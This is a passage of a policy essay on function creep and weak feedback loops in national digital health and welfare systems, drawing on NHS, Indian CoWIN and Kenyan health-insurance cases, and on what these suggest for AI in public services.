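The decision to create care.data was made openly and people could opt out on paper, but the responsible agency ignored the opt-outs, so people had no real chance to object. Understanding Patient Data's *New national data opt-out*, written by a member of the advisory groups for both care.data and the national opt-out that replaced its approach, blames care.data's poor communication, unclear opt-out process and weak governance. The care.data advisory group was formed two months after the programme launched, while the national opt-out's group was in place a year before launch.

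GP Data for Planning and Research is harder to classify as function creep, because it replaced an ageing system with a similar purpose. Otto (2026), in *Anatomy of Success*, reports that an extra 2 million patients withdrew permission for the NHS to share their data after the scheme launched in 2021. Patients had little time or information, the scheme included them automatically, and the NHS launched it before it had a secure place for researchers to work with the records. The paper favours wider use of health data. Otto wrote it for the Fabian Society, a think tank on the British left, with funding from the technology company HCLTech.

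This was probably not function creep, since the purpose had hardly changed and the opt-out worked well enough for 2 million people to use it. The case shows that a scheme can pass the test and still lose people's trust, and that patients may not know about a long-standing use of their data until someone proposes to update it. In a survey that Otto cites, 57% of people could not recall ever receiving information about the data in their records.

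The Federated Data Platform connects databases across the NHS. Its supplier is Palantir, an American company that also supports US national security surveillance, and opponents want the government to scrap the contract. The government says that the data must stay in the UK, that nobody abroad can view it and that Palantir cannot sell it. Large parts of the contract are redacted, so people outside government cannot check the limits on use or who could change them. There may be good security reasons for some redactions, but they prevent outsiders from answering the test's questions about open decisions and objections. They also make the lack of proven misuse less reassuring than it would be under a published contract.

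Suspicion that data will be put to a new use can cause harm even if that use never happens. Kornweitz describes how the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir to improve its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data.

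### Reuse that kept public trust

During the pandemic, England's National Immunisation Management System linked large amounts of patient data to work out who should be vaccinated first, then invited people and booked their appointments. Otto reports that the system had broad public backing because people quickly understood how it helped them and everyone else.

That explanation seems right but incomplete. The new use was also very close to the original one, since GPs hold records to look after their patients, and inviting them to be vaccinated is part of that. People could also see the result, which is not normally the case when their records go into a research database. They got a letter or message and could ignore it if they did not want the vaccine.

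OpenSAFELY had a harder task because it used patient records for research. It kept the records inside NHS systems and let researchers run analyses without seeing individual patients' data. The care.data plan would have copied records to a new place, where patients would have had to trust everyone with access. With OpenSAFELY they had to trust far fewer people, and its results informed decisions during the pandemic.

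The NHS is now expanding OpenSAFELY to research on other diseases, such as cancer. This resembles function creep, because a tool that began as an emergency response is becoming permanent. Announcing each new use and giving people a way to object should keep it from being creep. TraceTogether showed that a privacy design alone does not prevent creep.

### Whether strict limits cost lives

The main objection to strict limits on reuse is that they can lead to deaths by blocking useful data. Mothership (2021) reported that Balakrishnan made this argument about crime, telling Parliament it would be "unconscionable" to stop police acting on an offence that threatened someone's life or safety. The evidence from Singapore is limited, because police requested the data only once and it is unclear from the ministry's reply whether the data helped.

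The argument for reusing data without asking permission is stronger in health. If the NHS had asked every patient's permission before linking records for vaccination, frail people who do not answer letters might have waited longer for a dose. Singapore's strict deletion rule also had a drawback. When an MP asked how many cases TraceTogether had found, the Ministry of Health's *Assessing TraceTogether's contribution to COVID-19 contact tracing* stated that the ministry no longer had detailed data. Planners for the next pandemic will therefore struggle to judge how well the system worked. But the 2021 law allowed research on anonymised data, so the government could probably have kept a summary for evaluation and still deleted the personal records.

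Some critics would stop judging new uses of data by the purpose for which it was collected. IAPP's *On the death of purpose limitation* argues for judging each use by the interest it serves, while keeping limits on what organisations collect. This would allow more life-saving reuse, but the organisation that wants the data would usually be the one judging whether the use is justified. For example, a health ministry that set targets for health IDs would presumably have judged the targets to be in the public interest.

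Bangla and colleagues also point out that asking for consent once, at the start, suits a single medical procedure better than a digital system that collects data continuously and whose uses keep changing. Otto proposes letting patients use the NHS app to see and change who uses their data, though people without the app would need another way to do it.

The objection is strongest when decisions are slow. Singapore introduced a bill in Parliament about four weeks after the minister's admission, so an open decision can be quick when a government wants one. Creep can also reduce the supply of useful data. The 2 million patients who opted out in 2021 are now missing from research that relies on shared records, and they may differ from the patients who stayed. The estimates needed to compare lives lost to blocked data with lives lost because people withdraw do not appear to exist.

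### Whether AI makes creep easier

These cases required only a tick box and an old police power, not AI. The argument that AI will make function creep more common rests on three claims, about how flexible the models are, how public bodies buy them, and what happens to pilot projects.

The claim about flexibility is that a general-purpose model has no fixed function. Kenya's regression can only estimate a household's consumption, while a foundation model used to draft letters can also rank applicants without any change to the software. Kornweitz goes further and argues that algorithmic systems in general are built to be repurposed, so treating creep as an exception is misleading.

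This is true of the models but less true of the services built on them. An assistant with no access to tax records cannot start scoring taxpayers, however capable it is. Public bodies could limit the data each service can access. Biega and Finck, in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, found that data-driven systems could technically work with much less data than they use now. Even a narrow model can be repurposed, though. A formula that estimates what a family consumes would be just as convenient for deciding on school bursaries or loans, and nothing in it would prevent that use.

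Kornweitz also discusses a proposal by two law scholars, Fantin and Vogiatzoglou, to have police prediction systems pause when a use may be incompatible with their purpose, until a person decides. He objects that a pause can hurt people waiting for the system, for example to get documents. That is a good reason to keep a fallback route, but it does not seem a good one for letting the new use go ahead unchecked.

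The claim that new uses of AI need no new procurement is largely correct. A tender forces officials to write down what a system is for, but a public body that already has an AI assistant can use it for something else without a tender. If the assistant came with its office software, the body may never have held a tender for the AI itself. Procurement was never a strong safeguard, though. The Federated Data Platform has a formal contract, but outsiders still cannot read much of it.

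The National Audit Office tells audit committees to ask whether there is a legal basis for using the data, because legislation may restrict the data to one purpose. Checks like this work only if someone notices that a new use has begun, and an official who pastes a case file into an approved AI assistant may not think of it as a new use. A public list of approved uses would make new ones easier to notice.

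A supplier's terms can also limit what a model does, as Anthropic's did in its 2026 dispute with the US government. Both sides argued openly about the new uses, so this was not function creep, but the dispute shows that a government may not accept limits set by a company. Most people would not want a company to be the only one setting those limits.

Pilots are said to become permanent services without anyone deciding that they should. The National Audit Office lists "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls of trying out AI, though it gives no example. This could happen if a small trial gets light checks because little is at stake, then staff come to depend on it and the number of users grows. By the time the tool affects thousands of people, stopping it would disrupt the service, and the only approval on file would be for the trial.

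India's health IDs show that a pilot can spread far beyond its official limits, even without AI. Until 27 September 2021, the digital health programme was officially a pilot in six small territories, and people elsewhere could not create an ID on its website. Yet CoWIN was giving IDs to people across the country, and had created more than 120 million by the week of the national launch.

Kenya's AI model for setting health insurance premiums may be a recent case of function creep, depending on what other agencies told people when they collected their data. The Social Health Authority says it tries to take some of the model's inputs from government databases, so details a family gave another agency for a different purpose could now raise its premium. The reforms were public and members can ask for a review, but the authority has kept the model's weights secret, so a family cannot work out how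 much any one detail added.

The National Audit Office recommends starting with small, clearly defined, low-risk uses under a senior owner, and knowing in advance how the organisation will decide whether to stop, expand or redesign a pilot. An end date would make this advice harder to ignore. If a pilot stops automatically on a set day, a named person has to decide to continue it, which gives others a specific decision to object to.

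## Weak feedback loops

An end date forces somebody to decide whether a pilot should continue, but the decision will be a poor one if nobody has told them whom the system has harmed. That news travels along a feedback loop, which has five steps:

1. The system harms someone.
2. Somebody notices.
3. The evidence reaches a person with the power to act.
4. That person changes the system.
5. Somebody checks whether the change worked.

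A feedback loop can fail at any step, and the right fix depends on which step failed. Collecting more data helps when nobody has noticed the harm, but does little when a minister has seen the evidence and gone ahead anyway. The speed of the response also matters. India's government dropped CoWIN's online-only rule within six weeks, under pressure from the Supreme Court. In England, auditors and MPs reported delays in the National Programme for IT for five years before the government broke it up.

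### The missing baseline

It is hard to tell whether a system has made things better or worse without knowing how they were before. The Department of Health had no comprehensive baseline for the National Programme, so the National Audit Office could not compare the benefits the Department forecast in 2012 with those it had expected at the start. Each part of the programme had a business case, but some described the benefits only in words, and the business cases for the regional care records contracts contained no formal forecast of financial benefits.

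By March 2012 the estimated benefits came to about 51p for every pound spent. A long investment can be in deficit at that stage and still succeed, but without a baseline, nobody could tell whether this one was on course.

The benefit figures were also much less reliable than the cost figures. The Department did not make trusts supply data, so the teams responsible for electronic prescriptions and X-ray sharing received little and had to extrapolate. The officials in charge of each programme told the auditors they had been careful not to overestimate, but the Department did not systematically reduce the estimates to allow for optimism. For several programmes, 98% of the estimated benefits were still to come.

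The figures came late as well. In 2011 the Committee of Public Accounts asked for a statement of benefits up to March of that year. The Department sent a draft in July 2012, ten months after the government had announced that it would split up the programme.

Evaluators can't measure a baseline after launch, so they usually compare places that have the new system with places still waiting for it. The programme's delays left many places waiting, but the hospitals that went first were not typical. Robertson, Cresswell and colleagues point out in *Implementation and adoption of nationwide electronic health records in secondary care* (2010) that these early sites had received considerable attention, money and support. A simple comparison would probably have made the software look better than it was.

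### Counting records, doses and registrations

Without a measure of outcomes, officials tend to report whatever the system counts automatically. For the Summary Care Record, a short national record of a patient's medicines, allergies and bad reactions, regional centres reported the number of records to NHS Connecting for Health every week. By early 2010 the number had reached 1.5 million.

The Department of Health also commissioned independent researchers to find out whether anyone used the records. *Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England* (2010), by Greenhalgh, Stramer and colleagues, drew on computer logs of 416,325 consultations at out-of-hours and walk-in centres in three areas, 140 interviews, and observation of 214 consultations. The same group's earlier evaluation of the first four sites, *Introduction of shared electronic records* (2008), drew on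 250 staff interviews.

Clinicians opened a Summary Care Record in 4% of consultations. When the patient had a record, they opened it 21% of the time, which implies that only about 19% of patients had one. Whether a clinician opened an available record depended more on the individual clinician than on any other single factor. Some opened none, and one opened 84% of those available.

The interviews and observations helped explain these numbers. Many local GP practices had not joined, so some clinicians had stopped looking because they expected to find nothing. Others had no working smartcard, had forgotten a password or worried that opening a record would set off a privacy alert.

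Policymakers had hoped for safer care, shorter consultations and fewer referrals. Consultations where the clinician opened a record were slightly longer (a median of 10 minutes compared with 9), perhaps because clinicians looked up records for the more complicated cases. The researchers found no sign of fewer referrals and saw no consultation in which a record clearly made care safer, partly because clinicians were already cautious when they lacked information. They did not rule out a safety benefit, since serious medication errors are rare and unlikely to appear in a sample of 214 consultations. They also saw records help in smaller ways. For example, a nurse taking a call about a seemingly trivial request saw that the patient was on 12 medicines, some for serious illnesses, and called back sooner.

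In one of the three areas, the share of patients with a record rose from 19% to 31% in about a year and a half, while clinicians, who were keen at first, partly stopped using the records. An official watching the weekly count would have seen steady progress.

CoWIN's dashboard had a similar problem because it counted doses. During the shortage of May 2021, nearly every dose would have been used regardless of who got the slots, so the total depended on supply and could not have shown who was missing out. Counts of abandoned registrations and of searches that found no slot would have been more useful, though they would still have missed people who never reached the website.

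Many people complained about CoWIN in public. Mittal and Umamaheswaran used software to sort English tweets about the platform into positive and negative, and checked it against 500 tweets that three people had labelled by hand. About four in five of the tweets it put in a category belonged there. But a negative label did not distinguish a late password from a lack of slots or a side effect. The dataset came out in January 2025, so it is useful for research but could not help people trying to book in 2021. The platform's design changed during the campaign, so some complaints presumably reached its developers by other routes.

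### What Kenya's registration figure counts

On 18 November 2026, President Ruto told Kenya's parliament that 33.7 million people had registered with the Social Health Authority, compared with about 8 million under the old fund in 2022. He presented this as evidence that families were now better protected from medical bills.

The comparison is wrong, according to Africa Check's guide on allAfrica. In June 2022 the old fund had about 15.5 million principal members (the people who register a household) and 14.5 million dependants, or 30 million people in all. So registration has grown by roughly 4 million, not 26 million, though the two schemes do not count people in exactly the same way.

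Registering does not give a person active cover. At the end of March 2026, 30.13 million people were registered, but only 4.78 million were active contributors. By the end of July, registrations had passed 32 million and there were about 5 million active contributors, or 15.5% of those registered, according to Capital FM's *Only 1 in 6 SHA members actively contributing despite 32m registration* (2026).

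That percentage is too low, because the 32 million include dependants, who do not pay. A mother who pays for herself and three children counts as one contributor among four registered people. In March, 28% of the 16.8 million principal members were active contributors. If contributors have as many dependants as other members do, about 8.6 million people had paid-up cover that month, well above 4.78 million and far below 33.7 million.

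Kenya's old fund provides a baseline for this measure. Africa Check's *Kenya's president Ruto inflates wins on controversial health plan sign-ups* (2025) reports that the fund had 16.2 million registered members, of whom 7.1 million (44%) were active contributors. Unless the two schemes define "active" very differently, the number of people paying has fallen by about a third, even though joining is now compulsory.

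Some MPs have noticed this, including James Nyikal, who chairs the National Assembly's health committee and said in August that "registration is not enough". Outsiders are less able to check the headline figures because, as a State House spokesperson told Africa Check, they come from a live dashboard with limited access.

### Evidence that did not travel

Sometimes the people who notice a problem cannot report it to anyone who can fix it. In England, the Department of Health signed the contracts for new care records systems with the suppliers, and the hospitals that used the systems were not parties to them. Staff who found a fault therefore depended on other organisations to raise it with the supplier. Robertson and her colleagues studied five hospital and mental health trusts through interviews, documents and observation. Interviewees blamed the central contracts for convoluted communication,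 unrealistic timetables and software that could not keep up with changing priorities. Staff had little influence over the systems, but support for electronic records remained strong, including among clinicians.

The five trusts were an interim sample. The full evaluation followed 12 sites chosen to vary in size, location, type of care and software, according to *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds*, a later study that reused the evaluation's interviews. Workarounds, in which staff find their own way past a clumsy feature, can cause evidence to be lost because the work gets done and nobody reports a fault. *Building a house on shifting sand* (2012), by several members of the evaluation team, describes how hard it was to evaluate national record systems.

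The Department had the power to act, but it often did not know what was happening either. The National Audit Office received figures from the Department on Thursday 12 May 2011 and different figures from the suppliers the next day. The Department could not explain the differences before the auditors submitted their report the following Monday. It also could not say how much of the £1.8 billion it had paid suppliers was for each system.

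The agency running the Summary Care Record encouraged local organisations to create as many records as possible, promote their use and document the benefits they saw. This is a good way to collect success stories, but people documenting benefits have little reason to mention a record that was wrong.

Kenya published its premium formula in the official gazette in March 2024, seven months before launch. The formula referred to "household-specific and individual-specific indicators" without listing them. Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told Africa Uncensored that it might as well have been in ancient Egyptian. Because people could not apply the formula to their own households, it did not help them notice mistakes.

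Reporters waited from August to November 2025 for the list of variables in the premium model, which the Ombudsman made the Social Health Authority release. Lighthouse Reports says the authority at first refused to acknowledge the request. By the time it answered, the model had been setting premiums for 13 months.

Because the authority withheld the weights, outsiders also cannot test its defence. After the investigation was published, the authority said that its tool uses the lower end of the estimate for each household, according to Nairobi Leo. If so, it would charge poor families less than the reporters estimated with their rebuilt model, which would be an important correction. But the claim does not fit easily with the account of David Khaoya, an economist who worked on the early design. He recalled that the government chose to risk overcharging the poor. The authority could settle the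 question by publishing the weights and the size of the adjustment.

### Warnings that reached the top

In other cases the evidence reached people with power, but the feedback loop failed after that. The National Programme originally planned to deliver care records systems to NHS trusts and most GP practices by the end of 2007, and to finish adding features by 2010. The National Audit Office and the Committee of Public Accounts then repeatedly reported the same delays.

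| Year | Who reported | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | National Audit Office | Systems would arrive later than planned |
| 2007 | Committee of Public Accounts | Delivery was two years behind, and suppliers were struggling |
| 2008 | National Audit Office | Trusts would not all have full systems until 2014–15 |
| 2009 | Committee of Public Accounts | The 2014–15 date was in doubt, and the programme was not value for money |
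| 2011 | National Audit Office | Suppliers were unlikely to finish before the contracts ended in 2015–16 |

The Department changed course in late 2009 by giving hospitals more choice, more than three years after the auditors' first report. Ten-year contracts made any change slow and expensive.

Auditors can report accurate evidence and still recommend the wrong remedy, and here they may have contributed to the delay. In 2006 they recommended that the Department not let changes to suppliers' deadlines compromise the "vision of the fully integrated care record service". This was sensible advice if the problem was slow suppliers, but if the problem was the vision itself, it gave the Department a reason to carry on with it.

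Policymakers also appeared to overlook many recommendations from the evaluators of the Summary Care Record and kept some of the programme's most criticised components, according to *Why national eHealth programs need dead philosophers*, which Greenhalgh, one of the evaluators, co-wrote. In slides from a later talk, Greenhalgh quotes a press release of October 2010 in which Simon Burns, a health minister, said the government's decisions drew "a line under the controversies". Greenhalgh was judging the response to her own advice, and there were some changes. Burns's statement restricted the core record to medicines, allergies and adverse reactions, and promised to explain the right to opt out more clearly. In late 2008, the programme had already begun to require clinicians to ask patients before opening a record, and some professional bodies became more supportive.

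In Kenya, IDinsight delivered its final report on the model only days before the scheme began. It warned that without new survey data the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" premiums, particularly for low-income households. The consultants could hardly propose a better survey so late, so they advised the government to concentrate on managing the risks. To act on the warning, the government would have had to postpone the launch or change how it used the predictions.

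Other warnings seem to have come earlier, but the evidence for them is weaker. One unnamed source told Africa Uncensored that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned that the tool would struggle with irregular earnings. A former UN employee said the organisation had advised against using the system as it was. Another insider described resistance within the health ministry and said the scheme "was bulldozed through" under pressure from "a very high place". The insider thought the work would take years, but the president wanted it done in months.

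The government had reason to hurry because the old fund was deep in debt. But an insurer can launch on time with cautious premiums, for example by charging every informal household the minimum until it has better data. The published accounts show no sign that anyone seriously considered this.

It is also unclear whether there was ever a change to check in the fifth step. IDinsight handed over code for its revised model before the launch, but the authority was using the original a year later. Neither the authority nor Safaricom, the telecoms company that helped run the system, would say whether they had ever switched.

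### Relying on appeals

Kenya's designers did plan one feedback loop. Khaoya, who worked for Palladium, an American-funded consultancy advising the health ministry, expected overcharged households to appeal. IDinsight also recommended a way for people to contest unfair predictions, though it saw this as a safeguard for a model it distrusted.

Khaoya was right that overcharged households have more reason to speak up than undercharged ones, but his argument works only if most overcharged households appeal and most of those appeals succeed. If 20% appeal and 30% of their appeals succeed, the system corrects only 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of overcharges.

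The 20% depends on two steps. People have to realise that the premium is wrong, which is difficult when they cannot see how the authority calculated it, and then they have to appeal. If half of them realise and 40% of those appeal, the result is the same 20%. The table shows what effect different improvements would have.

| | Realise the premium is wrong | Appeal, if they realise | Succeed, if they appeal | Mistakes corrected |
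|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 40% | 30% | 6% |
| Every bill explains how the model reached it | 90% | 40% | 30% | 11% |
| Appealing is much easier | 50% | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| Appeals are much better at recognising mistakes | 50% | 40% | 90% | 18% |
| All three | 90% | 80% | 90% | 65% |

These inputs are illustrative, since there seem to be no published figures on how many Kenyans have appealed or how many succeeded. The result does not depend much on the exact numbers, because the shares multiply and a low share at any one step means few mistakes are corrected. Even the very good system in the last row leaves more than a third of mistakes uncorrected.

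Florence Atieno's case shows how the last step can fail. She lives in Huruma, a poor part of Nairobi, and tried the authority's automated appeal line when she struggled to pay her premium while pregnant. The line rejected her appeal without giving a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports. One case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a person can complete the process and still not know what evidence would have changed the answer. An appeal also has to consider information the model did not have, such as a lost job or a bad harvest, because running the same answers through the same formula will produce the same premium.

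The authority acknowledges that the model is imperfect. In the same statement, it called appeals "crucial", since incomes can fall and breadwinners can die, and said it was making the process simpler and faster. According to the table, simplifying the process alone would raise the share of corrected mistakes only from 6% to 12%.

A low number of appeals can also mislead officials. Suppose an authority assesses 1,000 households and overcharges 500 of them. If 100 households appeal and 30 win, an official could truthfully report that 90% raised no objection, even though 470 are still paying too much.

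The designers could have chosen instead to risk undercharging the rich. Those mistakes would have gone unreported, as Khaoya said, but the fund would have lost money instead of a family losing its cover. The authority would also have had other ways to find them. Government registers list vehicles, land and companies, which wealthy households are more likely to own, but they don't record whether a family is skipping meals.

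### Why a wrong refusal is hard to see

Predictive AI makes errors harder to notice, because a wrong refusal leaves no record of what would have happened otherwise. An auditor may later find a benefit payment to someone the tool wrongly approved, but people it wrongly refuses go away, and the agency never learns that they would have qualified. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the true outcome (the "label") is known only for the people the system selected.

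Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 400 qualify. An agency replaces one tool with a stricter one and checks everyone each tool approves.

| | Old tool | Stricter tool |
|---|---|---|
| People approved | 350 | 260 |
| Approved people who qualify | 300 | 250 |
| Share of approvals that are correct | 86% | 96% |
| Qualifying people refused | 100 | 150 |
| Exclusion error rate | 25% | 38% |

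The agency can see only the first three rows, so it would conclude that the stricter tool was better, although that tool wrongly refuses 50 more people. If the agency then trained the next version on its approved cases, the model would learn very little about the kinds of people the tool had been refusing.

Kenya's scheme charges people instead of refusing them, but it has a similar feedback gap. Registration records a household's roof and toilet but not what it consumes, so even millions more registrations would not reveal any wrong premiums. Nyambura reported that the authority had promised to keep refining the tool, but the lack of consumption data limits how far it can do so.

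The authority can see who does not pay, but not why. In August one MP, Robert Pukose, attributed non-payment mainly to a lack of awareness and urged the authority to work with local leaders to explain why people should pay. Others pointed to irregular and seasonal incomes, and the authority's chief executive said it was developing more flexible payment arrangements. Outreach and flexible payments are both reasonable ideas, but neither would lower a premium that the model had set too high.

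On 16 November 2026 the authority began a month of door-to-door visits across the country. According to allAfrica, it said the teams would help with registration, contribution records and flexible payments. The visits are also a rare chance to find out why people have not paid. Asking even a few hundred households what they spend in a normal month would give the authority its first recent evidence of how far off its premiums are.

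Human officials also refuse people wrongly, and their errors leave no more trace than a model's. A model is easier to check in one respect, because anyone with the formula can run it on households whose consumption they already know. Lighthouse Reports did this with a survey, and nobody could have tested thousands of clerks, each using their own judgement, in the same way. But a clerk who keeps meeting families that cannot pay may start to doubt the rules and tell a manager. Grace, the volunteer who registers people in Nairobi, has repeatedly met such families, though her job is to help people fill in the form, and the model sets the premium.

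## How far the lessons carry over to AI

Most of the failures described so far happened in systems that did not use AI, or, in Kenya, in a simple regression. Predicting from them what will happen with newer AI tools takes an argument with three premises:

1. Programmes such as CoWIN and the National Programme for IT went wrong because of traits they shared: national scale, users with no alternative, data held centrally, and decisions made far from the people affected.
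2. AI in public services has the same traits.
3. Nothing about AI offsets them.

If all three were true, AI services would tend to go wrong in the same ways. Each is only partly true, so the conclusion holds for some AI services much more than for others.

### Whether the shared traits caused the failures

Troubled programmes attract more study than those that go well, which makes failure look more common than it is. Suppose half of 100 national programmes go badly, and evaluators examine 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. They would study 40 failures and 10 successes, and their readers would think that four programmes in five fail. This bias distorts estimates of how often programmes fail more than explanations of how they fail. For example, the reasons the Maidstone data centre lost its systems in 2006 don't depend on how many other data centres were running smoothly.

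Some parts of the National Programme had the same traits and worked, which is a bigger problem for the premise. The broadband network was also national and centrally bought, yet it was ahead of its target by 2006. In *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, Cresswell and Williams (2026) compared three national NHS programmes using more than 1,000 interviews. They suggest that large programmes can succeed with fairly simple, standard applications, but tend to struggle with complex ones that need to work differently in each hospital.

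One of the three, the Global Digital Exemplar programme, allows a rough comparison with the National Programme because it moved decisions closer to the hospitals. From 2017 to 2021 it gave £302 million to digitally advanced hospitals and to partners that would learn from them. Many of the advanced hospitals were already planning the systems they installed, and many of those systems had worked elsewhere. A clinician at one hospital said that after a two-hour session with its partner, the hospital did in one year what had taken the partner five. But the programme chose hospitals that were already good with technology, so their success does not show that local control would have made the National Programme succeed.

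With so few cases, it is safer to consider each trait separately. The evidence is strongest that having no alternative to a digital system causes harm. In Jharkhand's randomised experiment, a compulsory digital step by itself cut some households' rations, and India seems to have reduced the exclusion CoWIN caused by allowing walk-ins. Putting equipment and data in one place makes a total outage possible almost by definition. Distance from the people affected probably slowed corrections in England and Kenya, though long contracts and political deadlines could also explain much of the delay. National scale explains the least, because it multiplies the harm from a failure but does not by itself cause one.

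### Which AI services share the traits

Organisations in British public services adopt much of their AI separately. The National Audit Office notes that individual departments are responsible for their own AI strategies, and for security, data protection and assurance. Some NHS purchases are neither purely local nor national. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025) evaluates a programme in which NHS England funded 12 networks, covering 66 trusts, to introduce AI that helps read chest scans. If the networks choose different tools, a fault in one tool need not affect every network.

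Piecemeal adoption burdens every organisation with testing what it buys. In *How do we make a success of Artificial Intelligence in health?*, Shah (2025), who heads the British Academy, worries that many small pilots could achieve less than they should without good assessment. Shah asks whether a central body could evaluate each tool once for everyone.

Unlike the national health rollouts, AI built into office software can spread without any public body launching a programme. Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now include AI tools by default, so a supplier can give thousands of officials the same assistant. MPs could examine the National Programme's contracts and call an agency to account for it, but an assistant that comes with email software may reach as many offices without such contracts or a responsible agency.

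The NHS is also returning to large national programmes. In July 2026 it announced a major rollout of AI tools within a £10 billion programme (Aldane, 2026, *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*). According to BMJ Group's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, the government expects £41 billion in benefits, much of it from an AI triage tool in the NHS app and from software that listens to consultations and writes them up. These plans are national in scale and centrally decided. Patients will have an alternative to the app only if surgeries still let them contact staff directly.

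AI tools also differ in how much they centralise data. A tool that reads chest scans can work on a hospital's own images, while a triage tool in a national app could easily collect everyone's symptoms in one place. It is more useful to ask whether a particular service has each of the four traits than to treat them as a description of AI in general.

### What AI can offset

AI could easily remove barriers like CoWIN's English-only website, since current models can translate a page or talk someone through a form in many languages. Explaining decisions is harder. A chat assistant could tell a Kenyan family why their premium is KSh650 only if the Social Health Authority gave it the secret weights of the model that sets premiums. Without them, the assistant could still produce a fluent explanation, but it would be a guess.

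The NHS AI Lab, a national programme to develop and test AI tools, provides better evidence that AI can catch mistakes. Mozaffar, who helped evaluate the Lab, describes a radiology tool that changed clinical decisions in nearly 8% of cases involving lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. In most of those cases, clinicians would probably have dismissed the finding without the tool. Hospitals using a stroke tool averaged a 5.7% rate of mechanical thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from the brain, compared with 3.6% nationally.

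Changing decisions does not always improve them, though, and hospitals that adopted the stroke tool may already have had stronger stroke teams. In a discussion reported in Global Government Forum's *‘Groundhog Day’*, NHS leaders warned that models trained mainly on American patients, or on British data in which white men are over-represented, could worsen health inequalities.

NHS Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* reports that one diagnostic tool saved an estimated £44 million across 150,000 patients, or about £293 each, while the project cost £1.25 million. The evaluators concentrated their calculations on mature tools whose benefits they could estimate with confidence. These tools are the Lab's successes, so the figures overstate the typical result, much as studies of troubled programmes overstate failure.

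AI may also give quicker feedback. Cresswell and Williams found that many of the Lab's tools could produce results sooner than electronic records, which bring benefits only after a hospital has reorganised much of its work. A hospital can find out sooner whether a tool that does one job is working, and drop it if not.

So the third premise is false as it stands, because AI can offset some causes of exclusion and catch some mistakes. But it does much less about single points of failure or function creep. A better stroke tool does not keep a hospital running when its supplier fails or limit who else sees the scans.

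### What the NHS AI Lab learned from earlier programmes

The AI Lab is a direct test of whether the NHS had learned from its earlier programmes, because it began only eight years after the government broke up the National Programme. NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care launched it in 2019 with a planned £250 million, which a spending review cut to £143.5 million. (Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* gives £170 million.)

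Researchers from the University of Edinburgh evaluated the Lab between March and December 2024. Arden & GEM, an NHS support organisation, helped estimate value for money. The team reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings and workshops. The interviewees included 22 NHS England staff, 15 academics and 14 suppliers, but the published breakdown has no separate category for patients. The evaluation is therefore better evidence of how the Lab ran than of which people its tools may have served badly.

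The Lab repeated the National Programme's mistake over baselines. Cresswell and Taylor write in *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care* that many of the Lab's projects had no baselines, which limited what anyone could conclude about their impact. One manager told the researchers that the business case had "sort of promised a lot" without leading to any baseline measures. A policymaker said "They don't really care what it is" when describing the pressure for numbers.

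Some projects could not show their full benefits within five years, partly because people underestimated how hard it would be to bring the tools into daily use. The tools depended on each hospital's data and computer systems. The National Programme was supposed to bring these up to standard, but many were still not good enough.

Other lessons had been learned. Many of the most successful projects involved clinicians who knew in detail how patients moved through the service, and used tools that tackled existing problems without a radical redesign. The Lab also spread its money over more than 80 projects, so it did not depend on any single one. NHS England had an outside firm collect practical lessons about evaluation in 2022 and 2023 and published them in *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations*.

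| | National Programme for IT | Global Digital Exemplars | NHS AI Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2002–2011 | 2017–2021 | 2019–2024 |
| Who delivered it | A central agency and regional suppliers | Hospitals, with central funding and support | Many separate projects, with little central coordination |
| How it used evaluation | Few findings reached the people running it | Findings shaped its strategy, and funding depended on progress | Mostly after the event |
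| Good baseline data | Lacking | Lacking | Lacking in many projects |

The Exemplar programme tried to avoid the National Programme's mistakes, which shows that the NHS can learn. But the AI Lab, which started only two years later, made much less use of evaluation while it was running. Cresswell and Williams blame this kind of forgetting on changes of minister, reorganised agencies and programme-by-programme funding. The Lab was also unluckier, since the pandemic began soon after its launch.

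The comparison concludes that lessons from the three programmes were strikingly similar and rarely applied. Some of the similarity comes from the method, because the same team evaluated all three with a shared framework and the comparison reports the themes that came up strongly every time. A problem found only in AI projects was therefore less likely to be included. The finding about baselines is better supported, because the National Audit Office separately found the same gap in the National Programme.

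### Failures that older programmes cannot teach about

When CSC's data centre failed in 2006, staff at 80 trusts could see that their screens were not working and turned to paper. But when a chat assistant gives someone the wrong deadline for an appeal, the answer looks the same as a correct one. Older software could make plausible mistakes too. The Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because it trusted faulty data from its Horizon accounting system, and Shah fears AI could cause a similar scandal. Kenya's regression, however, makes the same mistake every time it gets the same inputs, so a tester with the formula can find it. A language model may answer a question correctly during testing and then get the same question wrong for a member of the public.

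In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models for consistency. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

The researchers built each group from a question that at least one model had got wrong, so the best models may do better on ordinary enquiries. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text, which is a bad sign for services that ask people to photograph a payslip or an identity card. Small error rates also add up over a long application. If an assistant gets each of ten steps right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes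 only about 74% of applications without a mistake (0.97¹⁰).

A supplier's update can change an AI tool's answers. In *The Risk of Standing Still*, a Tony Blair Institute paper that favours faster adoption, Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues (2026) accept that some AI tools change after deployment and need continuous monitoring. A single evaluation is therefore less useful than it was for older software. A study at the end of a five-year programme, like the AI Lab's, could easily describe versions that nobody uses any more.

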